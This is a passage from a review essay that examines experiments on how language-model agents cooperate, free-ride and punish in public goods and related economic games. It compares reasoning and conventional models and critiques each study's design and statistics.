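The estimate is close to zero for GPT-4o and about one punishment token per agent per round for Llama. At the reported ratio, this would mean that Llama agents gave away nearly all of their second endowment as rewards. The estimate for o3-mini at high effort is about 2.6 tokens. Those agents contributed fairly generously but averaged 37 tokens, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Lo Iacono and colleagues calculate that members of the punishing group in Erfurt also earned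 only 36.7 tokens before round 5, but 47.1 afterwards. The o3-mini agents had 15 rounds and did not recover their losses.

Because agents pick their own group, this design cannot show how the option to punish affects contributions. Llama agents might have contributed just as much without it. In experiments that impose a punishment stage, it often fails to help. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that it lowered contributions in four of nine models, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports no gain at any model size.

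### The reasons agents gave

Agents had to justify every decision in writing, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the justifications into 15 categories, allowing more than one per text. When deciding how much to contribute, the increasingly cooperative agents cited cooperation in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 28.1 per cent for the o1-mini agents. The o1-mini agents cited free-riding in 28.3 per cent of cases and equilibrium strategy, which here means contributing nothing, in 35.9 per cent. For the cooperative agents, these figures were 0.1 and 3.6 per cent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that cooperative agents think in terms of collective welfare and defecting agents in terms of self-interest.

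Some of this is close to circular. An agent that contributes nothing can hardly explain its choice without mentioning free-riding, so the categories partly restate what the agents did. The written reasons also did not always match the actions. One o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute all 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

Despite their differences, the cooperative and defecting agents both relied on economic arguments, mostly about maximising payoffs. These arguments appeared in 94.5 per cent of the justifications for choosing a group among both kinds of agent, and in 86 per cent of the cooperative agents' and 92 per cent of the defecting agents' justifications for their contributions. One Llama agent wrote that the goal was to maximise payoffs, although the prompt had not set a goal. Judging by these texts, both kinds of agent wanted tokens but disagreed about how to get them.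 The Llama agents expected high contributions to bring in rewards and encourage others, whereas the o1-mini agents took the others' contributions as given. The Llama agents' expectation is more accurate in a group where the others do respond, so failing to cooperate does not necessarily show better reasoning about self-interest.

### Whether reasoning is to blame

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* is based on the finding that every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. If model type made no difference, seven models (counting o3-mini once) would split this way one time in 35. But that calculation treats the models as independent, and all three reasoning models come from OpenAI. OpenAI's two conventional models did contribute more than its reasoning models, but GPT-4o contributed only about one token more than o3-mini at high effort. The models also differ in size,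 training data and how their makers trained them to behave, any of which could affect how much they contribute.

The two single runs further weaken the case against reasoning. Because the seven agents in a run react to one another for 15 rounds, each run is only one observation, and an early burst of punishment can change the rest of the run. The remaining evidence is o1-mini, which did free-ride, and o3-mini, which contributed about half of its tokens and seldom free-rode.

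Only o3-mini allows a comparison of different amounts of reasoning in the same model. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.28 tokens at low to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high, the opposite of what the title would predict. However, at high effort, agents contributed 5 tokens or less in almost a third of cases, and 15 or more in two thirds. They also punished more relative to rewarding, which was closer to people's behaviour, and they earned less. There was only one run at high effort, so this is weak evidence for any effect of reasoning, but it doesn't support a general decline in cooperation.

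Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues anticipated a different objection, that the result might depend on the particular numbers in the game. They reran it with Llama and o1-mini, once for each change to the rules. These are the average contributions as a share of the endowment:

| Change to the game | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (five runs) | 94% | 27% |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 94% | 20% |
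| Multiplier of 2.5 | 94% | 7% |
| Punishment token removes 1 instead of 3 | 94% | 31% |
| Punishment token costs 3 instead of 1 | 92% | 17% |
| Endowment of 10 tokens | 95% | 50% |
| Endowment of 40 tokens | 86% | 15% |

The gap between the two models persists under every change, so it isn't an artifact of the original settings. The size of o1-mini's contributions is less stable, and with single runs we can't tell how much of the variation is chance. The free-riding rates also need careful interpretation, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the free-riding limit at 5 tokens even when the endowment was only 10, so an agent that gave half counted as a free-rider.

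Llama's agents contributed as much when punishment was a third as strong, which suggests that fear of fines did not keep them contributing. They also ignored large changes in the multiplier, which, as in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, points to a general tendency of the model.

Another check used a prompt that described the game as a community project with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama again contributed 94 per cent. The share of o1-mini's contributions that counted as free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent. This is a sizeable change for a rewording, but it again comes from a single run. The new prompt mentioned the second 20 tokens only for those who joined the Accountable group. This should have made the group attractive to an agent trying to maximise its tokens, at least until it saw the first round's payoffs, but o1-mini agents still chose it in only 29 per cent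 of cases.

These checks answer the objection about the rules, but they compare only the most and the least cooperative model, so they cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences between the two. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires an experiment that adds step-by-step reasoning to one model and changes nothing else.

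## Step-by-step reasoning and the willingness to give and to punish

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a public goods game. The model contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in about 40 per cent or less when it had to reason first. The title comes from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided quickly cooperated more than people who took their time. Later studies of speed and cooperation in people have had mixed results.

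### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

In Li and Shirado's game, four players start with 100 points each and choose to contribute either all of them or none. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the four players, so the marginal per-capita return is 0.5. Each player ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. A lone free-rider ends with 250, and the three contributors with 150 each. The model chooses only once, but the prompt describes future interaction as uncertain. The prompt does not specify a goal.

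Li and Shirado added reasoning in two ways. For chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o had to write a list of reasoning steps before its conclusion, and they asked again whenever the list had the wrong length. For reflection, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again. Each condition had 100 trials:

| Condition | Trials in which GPT-4o contributed |
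|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% |
| Five or six reasoning steps | roughly 40% |
| 15 reasoning steps | 33% |
| Reflection on a first answer | roughly 40% |

The two rough figures are based on reported falls of about 60 and 57.7 per cent. They are nearly the same whether these falls are percentage points or shares of the original rate. Most of the drop happened by the fifth or sixth step, and later steps made little difference.

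One trial with five reasoning steps suggests how they lowered contributions. GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, and compared them. In the last step it allowed for uncertainty and set out to maximise its own interest. Huynh and colleagues wrote that selfish goal into their prompt, but nobody gave it to GPT-4o in this trial. The model seems to have adopted it on its own, perhaps because texts that analyse such games usually assume selfish players.

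Some of the fall could come from the model's answers becoming more erratic, since randomness would pull a contribution rate of 96 per cent down towards 50 per cent. The 33 per cent after 15 steps is too low for randomness alone to explain. The result for reflection is less clear, because a request to respond again may sound like a hint that the first answer was wrong. Making the same request of a model that starts by keeping its points would show whether reflection leads models to keep their points or just to change their answers.

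### Three games of giving and three of punishing

Li and Shirado then compared conventional and reasoning models from five families, with 100 trials per model and game. They measured cooperation with the public goods game and two others. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them all to the other, who receives double. A player who gives loses 100 points, compared with 50 in the public goods game, where half of a contribution comes back.

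In two of the punishment games, the model can impose the same fine, but in different roles. In second-party punishment, the model is the victim. It and a partner start with 100 points each, and each can give 50, which the other receives doubled. The model learns that it gave and the partner did not, which leaves it with 50 points and the partner with 200. It can then do nothing or pay 6 points, 1 for every 5 removed, to remove 30 of the partner's points. The fine would leave the partner with 170, still more than the 150 it would have had if it had also given.

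In third-party punishment, the model is a bystander. It sees participant B take from participant C, which gains B 30 points and loses C 50. The model can again give up 6 points to remove 30, this time from B. The fine cancels B's gain, but C gets nothing back.

In the remaining game, the ultimatum game, a partner proposes how to split 100 points, and the model names the lowest offer it would accept. If the offer is lower, both get nothing. Li and Shirado count a higher minimum as more willingness to punish, because the model gives up its own share when it refuses an offer.

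| | Contributes, public goods | Gives, prisoner's dilemma | Share given, dictator | Punishes as victim | Punishes as bystander | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 50% | 13% | 98% | 10.0 |
| o1 | 20% | 16% | 42% | 4% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% | 3% | 30% | 74% | 81% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% | 49% | 90% | 95% | 10.0 |
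| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 79% | 100% | 21.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41% | 92% | 97% | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% | 96% | 32% | 74% | 100% | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64% | 100% | 50% | 96% | 100% | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0% | 0% | 10% | 57% | 59% | 21.2 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude and Qwen rows are the most informative because Li and Shirado switched extended thinking on and off in nominally the same model. Claude's cooperation fell by only 4 to 6 percentage points in the two all-or-nothing games, while Qwen's fell to zero in both. In the other three families, the reasoning model also had different training, although Li and Shirado assume that each pair shares much of its foundation. Conventional models don't always cooperate either. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated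 in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, far less often than Claude did with extended thinking.

The effect on punishment is less consistent. All five reasoning versions punished less than their counterparts when they were the victims. As bystanders, o1, Gemini and Qwen punished less, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished in every trial, slightly more often than their counterparts. Those two also demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game. Li and Shirado report a consistent reduction in norm enforcement in their abstract, but their results support this for only three of the five model families.

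GPT-4o paid 6 points to punish a thief in 98 of 100 trials, but paid to punish only 13 times when it had lost out itself. One would expect the reverse if something like anger at a personal loss drove its punishment. The wording may matter, since taking from someone sounds worse than failing to give. The fine also has a smaller relative effect on a partner with 200 points, which may matter too. Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not vary the order of the options, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look cooperative and punitive. GPT-4o did not always pick the first option, though, since it punished in only 13 per cent of the trials where it had lost out.

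### Mixed groups over ten rounds

In a third experiment, groups of four agents played the public goods game for ten rounds. The number of agents running on o1 varied from zero to four, and the rest ran on GPT-4o. Each agent received 100 points every round and saw what the others had done. Agents could not fine each other.

Because everyone in a group gets the same share of the pool, an agent that keeps its points earns exactly 100 more than one that contributes. GPT-4o began by contributing about 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent. From these rates one can work out what each agent should expect to earn in the first round:

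| Group | Each GPT-4o agent | Each o1 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | – |
| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
| Two GPT-4o, two o1 | 120 | 195 |
| One GPT-4o, three o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 |
| Four o1 | – | 120 |

Replacing one GPT-4o agent with an o1 agent raises that seat's earnings by 37.5 points and lowers the earnings of each of the other three seats by 37.5, whichever models fill them. The choice of model is therefore a social dilemma too. If four people each wanted the agent that earns the most, they would all choose o1 and earn 120 points each, instead of the 195 each would earn if all four chose GPT-4o.

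The o1 agents' advantage shrank over the rounds. In mixed groups, GPT-4o agents contributed less and less, most steeply where they were outnumbered, while o1 agents' contributions rose somewhat. In the evenly mixed groups, contributions fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50. Total group earnings dropped with each additional o1 agent, from an average of 3,932 points in all-GPT-4o groups to 740 in all-o1 groups.

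These totals seem to exclude the points that agents received at the start of each round. Four agents who always contributed would gain 4,000 points over ten rounds on top of their 4,000 points in endowments, and 3,932 is about 98 per cent of that gain. With the endowments included, the all-GPT-4o groups would have about 1.7 times as many points as the all-o1 groups, instead of more than five times as many.

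No agent in these games inherited a strategy or copied another, although Li and Shirado call the games evolutionary. If agents had copied the top earners in their own group, o1's behaviour would probably have spread. Selection between groups would have favoured GPT-4o's behaviour, in line with Celiktemel and colleagues' results for evolved prompts.

### Whether reasoning makes newer models selfish

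Later comparisons give less reason to think that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares two models with and without thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 per cent of the time in one mode and 40 per cent in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. These games usually lasted ten rounds, so agents could reciprocate, which they could not do in Li and Shirado's single-choice games. But repetition can't fully explain the difference from Li and Shirado's results, since *CoopEval* found that recent models defect in one-off dilemmas whether they reason or not.

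Longer histories can also make a model contribute less often, even when it does not reason step by step. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout played a public goods game without reasoning. It always contributed when it saw no history, but only about 70 per cent of the time when it saw the longest histories.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests how reasoning models may differ from conventional ones. Three older conventional models and three newer reasoning models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Overall cooperation differed little, at 43 to 57 per cent for the older models and 52 to 57 per cent for the newer ones. But the newer models adjusted sharply to their partner, cooperating 91 per cent of the time with a generous one and 18 per cent with an exploitative one.

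De Melo and colleagues also tried a harmony game, in which cooperating gives a player the highest payoff whatever the other player does. The newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time, sometimes because they were trying to match a partner who had defected. A better grasp of the payoffs would produce this difference, but a general drift towards selfishness would not, because the selfish choice in this game is to cooperate. De Melo and colleagues caution that the newer models also differ in training and size. The newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game when given less room to think, so reasoning at the moment of choice is probably only part of the cause.

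Other evidence fits a less flattering explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because human feedback rewards prosocial answers. They suspect the greed comes from reasoning techniques that go back to programs for games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found some models withholding help they could have given at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning. A habit of treating every exchange as a contest might explain this, but a correct reading of the payoffs would not.

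### Models that punish almost every unfair split

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Outraged AI* that reasoning models readily give up points to punish a stranger on another stranger's behalf, which they would never do if they calculated only their own gain. In each of 60 trials, an observer sees one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or in one of five unequal ways from 16–14 to 20–10. The observer has 10 points and can give up a preset number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each trial involves a new pair, so the observer gains nothing if punishment changes the divider's later behavior.

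Liu and colleagues gave this task to 1,017 people and to the same number of agents from each of four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's prompt described one of the human participants, including that person's score on a scale of sensitivity to injustice.

All four models punished more than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models accepted equal splits and punished a 16–14 split about as much as more unequal ones. This is harsh, since a player who took one point more than half loses all 16.

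Cost also reduced punishment less in the models than in people. Liu and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.29 for people, 0.23 for o3-mini, 0.18 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 for DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were therefore closest to people. After accounting for unfairness and cost, each also punished less than the conventional model from the same company. This comparison is not very informative for OpenAI's models, because GPT-3.5 is much older than o3-mini, but the difference is in the same direction as in Li and Shirado's results for victims.

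Before choosing, agents rated how pleasant or unpleasant their emotion was, and how intense, on scales from −100 to 100. They punished more when they rated their emotion as more unpleasant. To test whether giving the ratings affected the choice, Liu and colleagues ran the task again without asking for them. Asking about emotion increased punishment in both people and models, and more so in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people.

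Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between emotion and punishment can't simply come from the training data, and that an intermediate emotional state may be guiding the choice. The experiment does not establish this. A model trained on many stories of outraged people taking revenge should punish more once its own text contains a rating of −60, even without such a state. Liu and colleagues checked that, for people, entering a sum on the same kind of grid did not have the same effect as rating an emotion. They report no such check for the models, so merely adding a question might have changed the agents' choices. The experiment does show that a researcher can raise the punishment rate without changing the payoffs.

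Reasoning does not seem to make models less susceptible to emotional text either. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness led thinking models to give more in a dictator game, and the effect was weaker and less consistent in models without thinking.

### The model that rarely punished

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same 60-trial task with five conventional models. The two teams share two members, so this is not an entirely independent test. DeepSeek-V3 again punished most, largely regardless of cost. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B also punished often. Qwen-2.5 7B rarely did, and unfairness and cost had little effect on its decisions.

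Qwen-2.5's low punishment rate is especially striking because the prompt encouraged punishment. It called the agent a judge, stated that any split other than 15–15 was not absolutely fair, and asked for an emotion rating before the choice. Each agent also had a described personality that included a score for moral identity. All of this had little effect on Qwen-2.5, whose emotion ratings also stayed closer to neutral than those of the other models. The low rate does not extend to every model from the same developer, since Qwen3-30B punished in every one of Li and Shirado's bystander trials.

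GPT-3.5 punished far more than people did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but the GPT models were close to the average of Zhou and colleagues' 54 volunteers. The wording of the task or the choice of volunteers could account for the difference, so it is risky to call a model harsher than people based on one experiment.

Zhou and colleagues quote the reasons agents gave for paying $5 to punish an 18–12 split. DeepSeek-V3 had two agents with different personalities punish, and its explanations matched each personality. It cited moral identity and empathy for a caring and dutiful agent, and low agreeableness and high anxiety for one that was disagreeable, anxious and unusually low in altruism. In the GPT-4o versions, both agents also punished, partly to encourage fairer splits in later rounds, although every round brought new players.

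### Why the same model can refuse to give and still punish

DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game and never gave in their prisoner's dilemma, yet it paid to punish the thief in all 100 trials. Selfish calculation explains only the first two results. A plausible explanation for all three is that the model gives the standard answer to each task, which makes it look greedy in the games and principled when it punishes. Textbooks present the prisoner's dilemma as a game in which a rational player defects. In the bystander's task, the model decides whether to penalise a wrong that has already happened, and the expected answer is to do so.

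How often GPT-4o punishes depends heavily on the setting. It punished in 98 per cent of Li and Shirado's bystander trials, but in fewer than 2 per cent of encounters in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, where stingy recipients were common. Agents in the donor game were told to maximise their units, which makes a fine hard to justify unless it changes what others do later, and donors could refuse to give instead of punishing. Li and Shirado's bystander must either give up 6 points to punish the thief or let the thief keep the gain.

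In a repeated game, the value of a fine depends on how the punished player responds. That player may contribute more, retaliate as one of the cheats did in Horiguchi and colleagues' study, or leave the group as the heavily fined o1-mini agent did. None of this can happen when an observer judges a stranger it will never meet again, so a high punishment rate in that setting doesn't show whether the model would punish at the right moment or stop once a free-rider had begun to contribute.

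The observer in these tasks is the only one who can punish. An agent that always punishes when it is alone might still become a second-order free-rider in a group of four. One could test this by telling the agent that three other observers have the same choice, while keeping the theft and the cost of imposing the fine the same.

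## When the option to punish lowers contributions

A repeated public goods game can show whether fines change behaviour, which a single judgment of a stranger cannot. Two studies from 2026 ran this game on small language models with settings that economists often use with people: four players, ten rounds, 20 tokens each per round, a return of 0.4, and fines that cost 1 token for every 3 they remove. In both studies, contributions in the final round were often lower when players could punish than when they could not.

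### Spending on fines in eleven open-weight models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which Raad Bin Tareaf released in August 2026, compares twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with published results from people. Each model fits on one consumer graphics card, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Eleven completed enough public goods games to analyse.

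Without punishment, only one of the eleven models, Qwen3-32B, reproduced the decline seen in people, with contributions falling from 15 per cent of the endowment to zero. Contributions ended higher than they started in seven models and never changed in the other three. By the final round, agents running on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave at least 97 per cent of their endowment.

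Those four models already contributed close to the maximum, so fines could not raise their contributions much, and the only large change possible was a fall. Only Qwen3-32B had low contributions, the problem that punishment solves in people, and its contributions could not fall any further.

With the option to punish, final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The largest fall was 53 per cent of the endowment, or 10.6 tokens. The other two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never bought a fine, and their contributions did not change.

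Most models used fines freely. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 per cent of runs, and median spending was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. At this rate, a group of four spends 10 tokens a round to remove 30, a total loss of 40. A group earns only 48 tokens a round more when everyone contributes fully than when nobody contributes, so fines on this scale would destroy most of the gain from cooperation. The Gemini agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game also fined one another often enough to make their populations poorer.

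Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on fines, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across the eleven models. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand that they can punish, but that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people.

A correlation across models doesn't establish that punishment lowered contributions. Agents may have punished more because contributions were falling, as people do when others give less than they should. Another trait, such as a tendency to use every option in the prompt or a poor grasp of the rules, could also cause heavy punishment and low contributions. Some of the correlation comes from the two models that never punished and never changed. If they rank at the end on both measures, the correlation among the other nine is about −0.7.

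A better test is to compare how much an agent gives in the round after it is fined with how much a similar unfined agent gives. Bin Tareaf published the transcripts, so anyone could make this comparison. Even then, part of the fall in contributions might come from the prompt's wording. Presenting the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 per cent of the endowment, and a punishment stage adds far more text to the prompt. One could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of being fined by describing the punishment stage to agents but having the program ignore the fines they impose.

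### Six sizes of the same model

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by Po Han Teo from June 2026, keeps to one model family, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo took the design from the experiment with people that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). The table gives average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens, for models trained to follow instructions:

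| Model size | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
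| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

The targeting slope is the change in punishment an agent receives for each extra token it contributes, so a positive slope means that higher contributors are punished more. The retaliation correlation measures how strongly the punishment an agent receives in one round is associated with the punishment it deals out in the next.

Contributions fell at all six sizes. Teo gives no margins of error for these changes, so any one of them could be due to chance. But if punishment made no difference, all six would move in the same direction only one time in 32.

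For comparison, Teo estimates that the option to punish raises people's contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The direction of the change is a more informative comparison than its size, because the 7B agents already gave 15.56 tokens without punishment and could have added at most 4.4.

### Antisocial punishment in people

The option to punish doesn't always help people either. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. How harshly people punished free-riders differed only moderately between cities. There was very little antisocial punishment, which targets players who gave as much as the punisher or more, in Boston, but in some other cities these players were punished about as much as free-riders.

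These are the average contributions over all ten rounds in six of the cities:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most antisocial punishment. Across the 16 cities, contributions tended to be lower where there was more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

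Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had fined them, but they could guess it was a high contributor. In the data as a whole, the more punishment people received in one round, the more they spent on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weak or absent in the others. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including a wish to come out ahead of the others, resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad, and dislike of anyone who deviates from the group. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weak.

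Fining contributors gives people less reason to contribute. In cities with a lot of antisocial punishment, low contributors responded less to being fined. Across groups, Herrmann and colleagues found that one more point of free-rider punishment was associated with later contributions about half a token higher, while one more point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower. But low contributions may also lead to antisocial punishment, because participants in cities with heavy antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been fined.

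In people, antisocial punishment can cancel the benefit of fines, but it did not clearly push contributions below their level without fines. Even in Athens, contributions fell by only 0.7 tokens, and the drop was not statistically significant. Alsobay, Rand and Watts (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 variants of the game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. It is therefore not unusual for punishment to make a group poorer, but it rarely lowers people's contributions as it did in Bin Tareaf's and Teo's models.

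### Fines on the wrong players

Misdirected punishment is the most obvious explanation for the models, and one can work out how well-aimed fines need to be. A token in the pool costs the contributor 0.6 on balance. If each extra token changes the punishment an agent receives by *s* points, and each point removes 3 tokens, contributing pays only when

3 × *s* < −0.6, or *s* < −0.2.

Assuming Teo's slopes count the points from all three other players, only the 32B model meets this condition. With a slope of −0.25, contributing an extra token saves its agents 0.75 tokens in fines, slightly more than the 0.6 it costs them. At 1.5B, where the slope is 0.62, contributing an extra token costs 0.6 plus 1.86 in fines. Agents in that group would do best to contribute nothing, by a wider margin than if there were no fines.

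The explanation fits five of the six sizes fairly well. Contributions fell by about 2 tokens in each of the three models with clearly positive slopes (1.5B, 7B and 14B), and fell little in the 0.5B and 32B models, whose slopes are near zero or negative. The exception is the 3B model, which has a slope of almost exactly zero but the largest fall.

Its agents may have fined everyone alike. If four agents contribute the same amount and all fine one another, Herrmann and colleagues would count every fine as antisocial, but the slope would be zero. Indiscriminate fines reduce everyone's earnings without giving anyone a reason to contribute more. The 32B result is harder to explain this way, since its agents had a small incentive to contribute more but gave half a token less.

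The slope estimates are uncertain. At 7B, the slope is 0.54 over all rounds but −0.54 in the first round. Copies of one model may well begin with similar contributions, so the first-round slope may depend on differences of a token or two. Teo regards the targeting pattern as a secondary observation that needs replication. Bin Tareaf reports how much agents spent on fines but not whom they fined, so his results can't confirm the pattern.

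### What the agents knew about the fines

Revenge explains some antisocial punishment in people, but Teo found little evidence of it in these agents. The retaliation correlations are all close to zero, and the 1.5B and 14B agents already punished high contributors more in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo concludes that the agents punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex.

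The first-round result rules out revenge as the origin of the pattern. The correlations are much weaker evidence against revenge because of how Teo wrote the prompts. When an agent decides whom to fine, the only information its prompt gives about the game so far is what each player contributed in the current round. The prompt doesn't show whether anyone fined the agent in the previous round, so this design would produce correlations near zero even if the model had a strong tendency to retaliate.

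A more serious problem is that none of the contribution prompts in the appendix mentions a punishment stage. Teo writes that the appendix reproduces every prompt the agents received. If it does, agents chose their contributions without knowing that the others could fine them, so the threat of a fine could not have deterred low contributions in advance. Fehr and Gächter's participants knew they could be fined, and gave more as soon as the option to punish appeared.

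The agent could still react to its losses. The contribution prompt lists what it gave in each earlier round, what the others gave and what it earned. In one of Teo's sample prompts, an agent gives 12 tokens, the others give 10, 14 and 8, and it earns 25.6. Four punishment points would reduce this to 13.6. If the listed earnings are after fines, the agent sees, without explanation, that it gave 12 tokens and ended up with less than the 20 it started with. Giving less would be a sensible response. On this reading, the experiment measures how agents react to unexplained losses, and adding a sentence about fines to the contribution prompt might change the result.

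The same gap affects Teo's test of whether agents read punishment as hostility. Teo kept the costs of the fine the same but gave it four different names. These are the final contributions:

| Model size | No fines | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
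| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The main results come from the "deduction" wording. Contributions were lower than without fines in 15 of the 16 combinations of wording and size, so the fall doesn't depend on one word. The harshest word also didn't lower contributions the most. Averaged over the four sizes, agents gave 10.6 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 8.6 when it referred only to points. Teo therefore attributes the fall to the cost of the fines rather than the connotations of the word.

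The name appears only in the prompt for imposing fines, so the fined agent never reads it. The table can therefore show whether a harsh word makes agents fine more or less, but not whether agents react differently to being fined when the fine is called a "punishment" rather than a "fee". The differences between names are surprisingly large. At 14B they span 4.8 tokens, more than twice the fall in the main results. If that spread is mostly chance, the main results are less certain than they look.

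The data on fines may also understate the true amounts of punishment, because Teo's program recorded a fine of zero when it could not read an agent's answer. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes and correlations, but false zeros that occur at random would pull both towards zero.

The idea that agents read punishment as hostility therefore remains untested. A cleaner experiment would have the program impose the fines itself. Some agents would lose 6 tokens and be told that another player had punished them for giving too little, others would lose 6 tokens to a neutral charge, and the rest would lose nothing. If the idea is right, the first group should cut its next contribution the most.

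### Agents that never change

Two of Bin Tareaf's models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished. In every run without the option to punish, Qwen3-8B agents gave everything and Qwen3-14B agents gave exactly half, in both the first and last rounds. Adding the option made no difference to either model's contributions, which suggests that the agents were giving a set amount rather than managing to cooperate without fines.

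Other games in the same study show how little Qwen3-8B responds to payoffs. In an ultimatum game over 100 points, it accepted all 540 offers it received, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Qwen3-14B's behavior did vary, but in a prisoner's dilemma its cooperation dropped by 58 percentage points merely because the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order. Bin Tareaf switched off both models' step-by-step reasoning, and they might respond more to incentives with it on.

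In some models, fines fail to raise contributions because the agents don't respond to what happens to them. This can't explain why contributions fell in other models, since an unresponsive agent wouldn't give less after a fine. Agents in those models must have responded to something about the punishment stage, whether the fines, the lower earnings or only the longer prompt.

### Larger models

Neither Bin Tareaf nor Teo tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and much larger models give mixed results. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four of them in one group: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The agents played ten rounds with fines at the same 1-to-3 rate. When they could also message one another, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent of the endowment, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to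 128. Their explanation is that agents who announced they would cooperate became targets for both free-riding and punishment.

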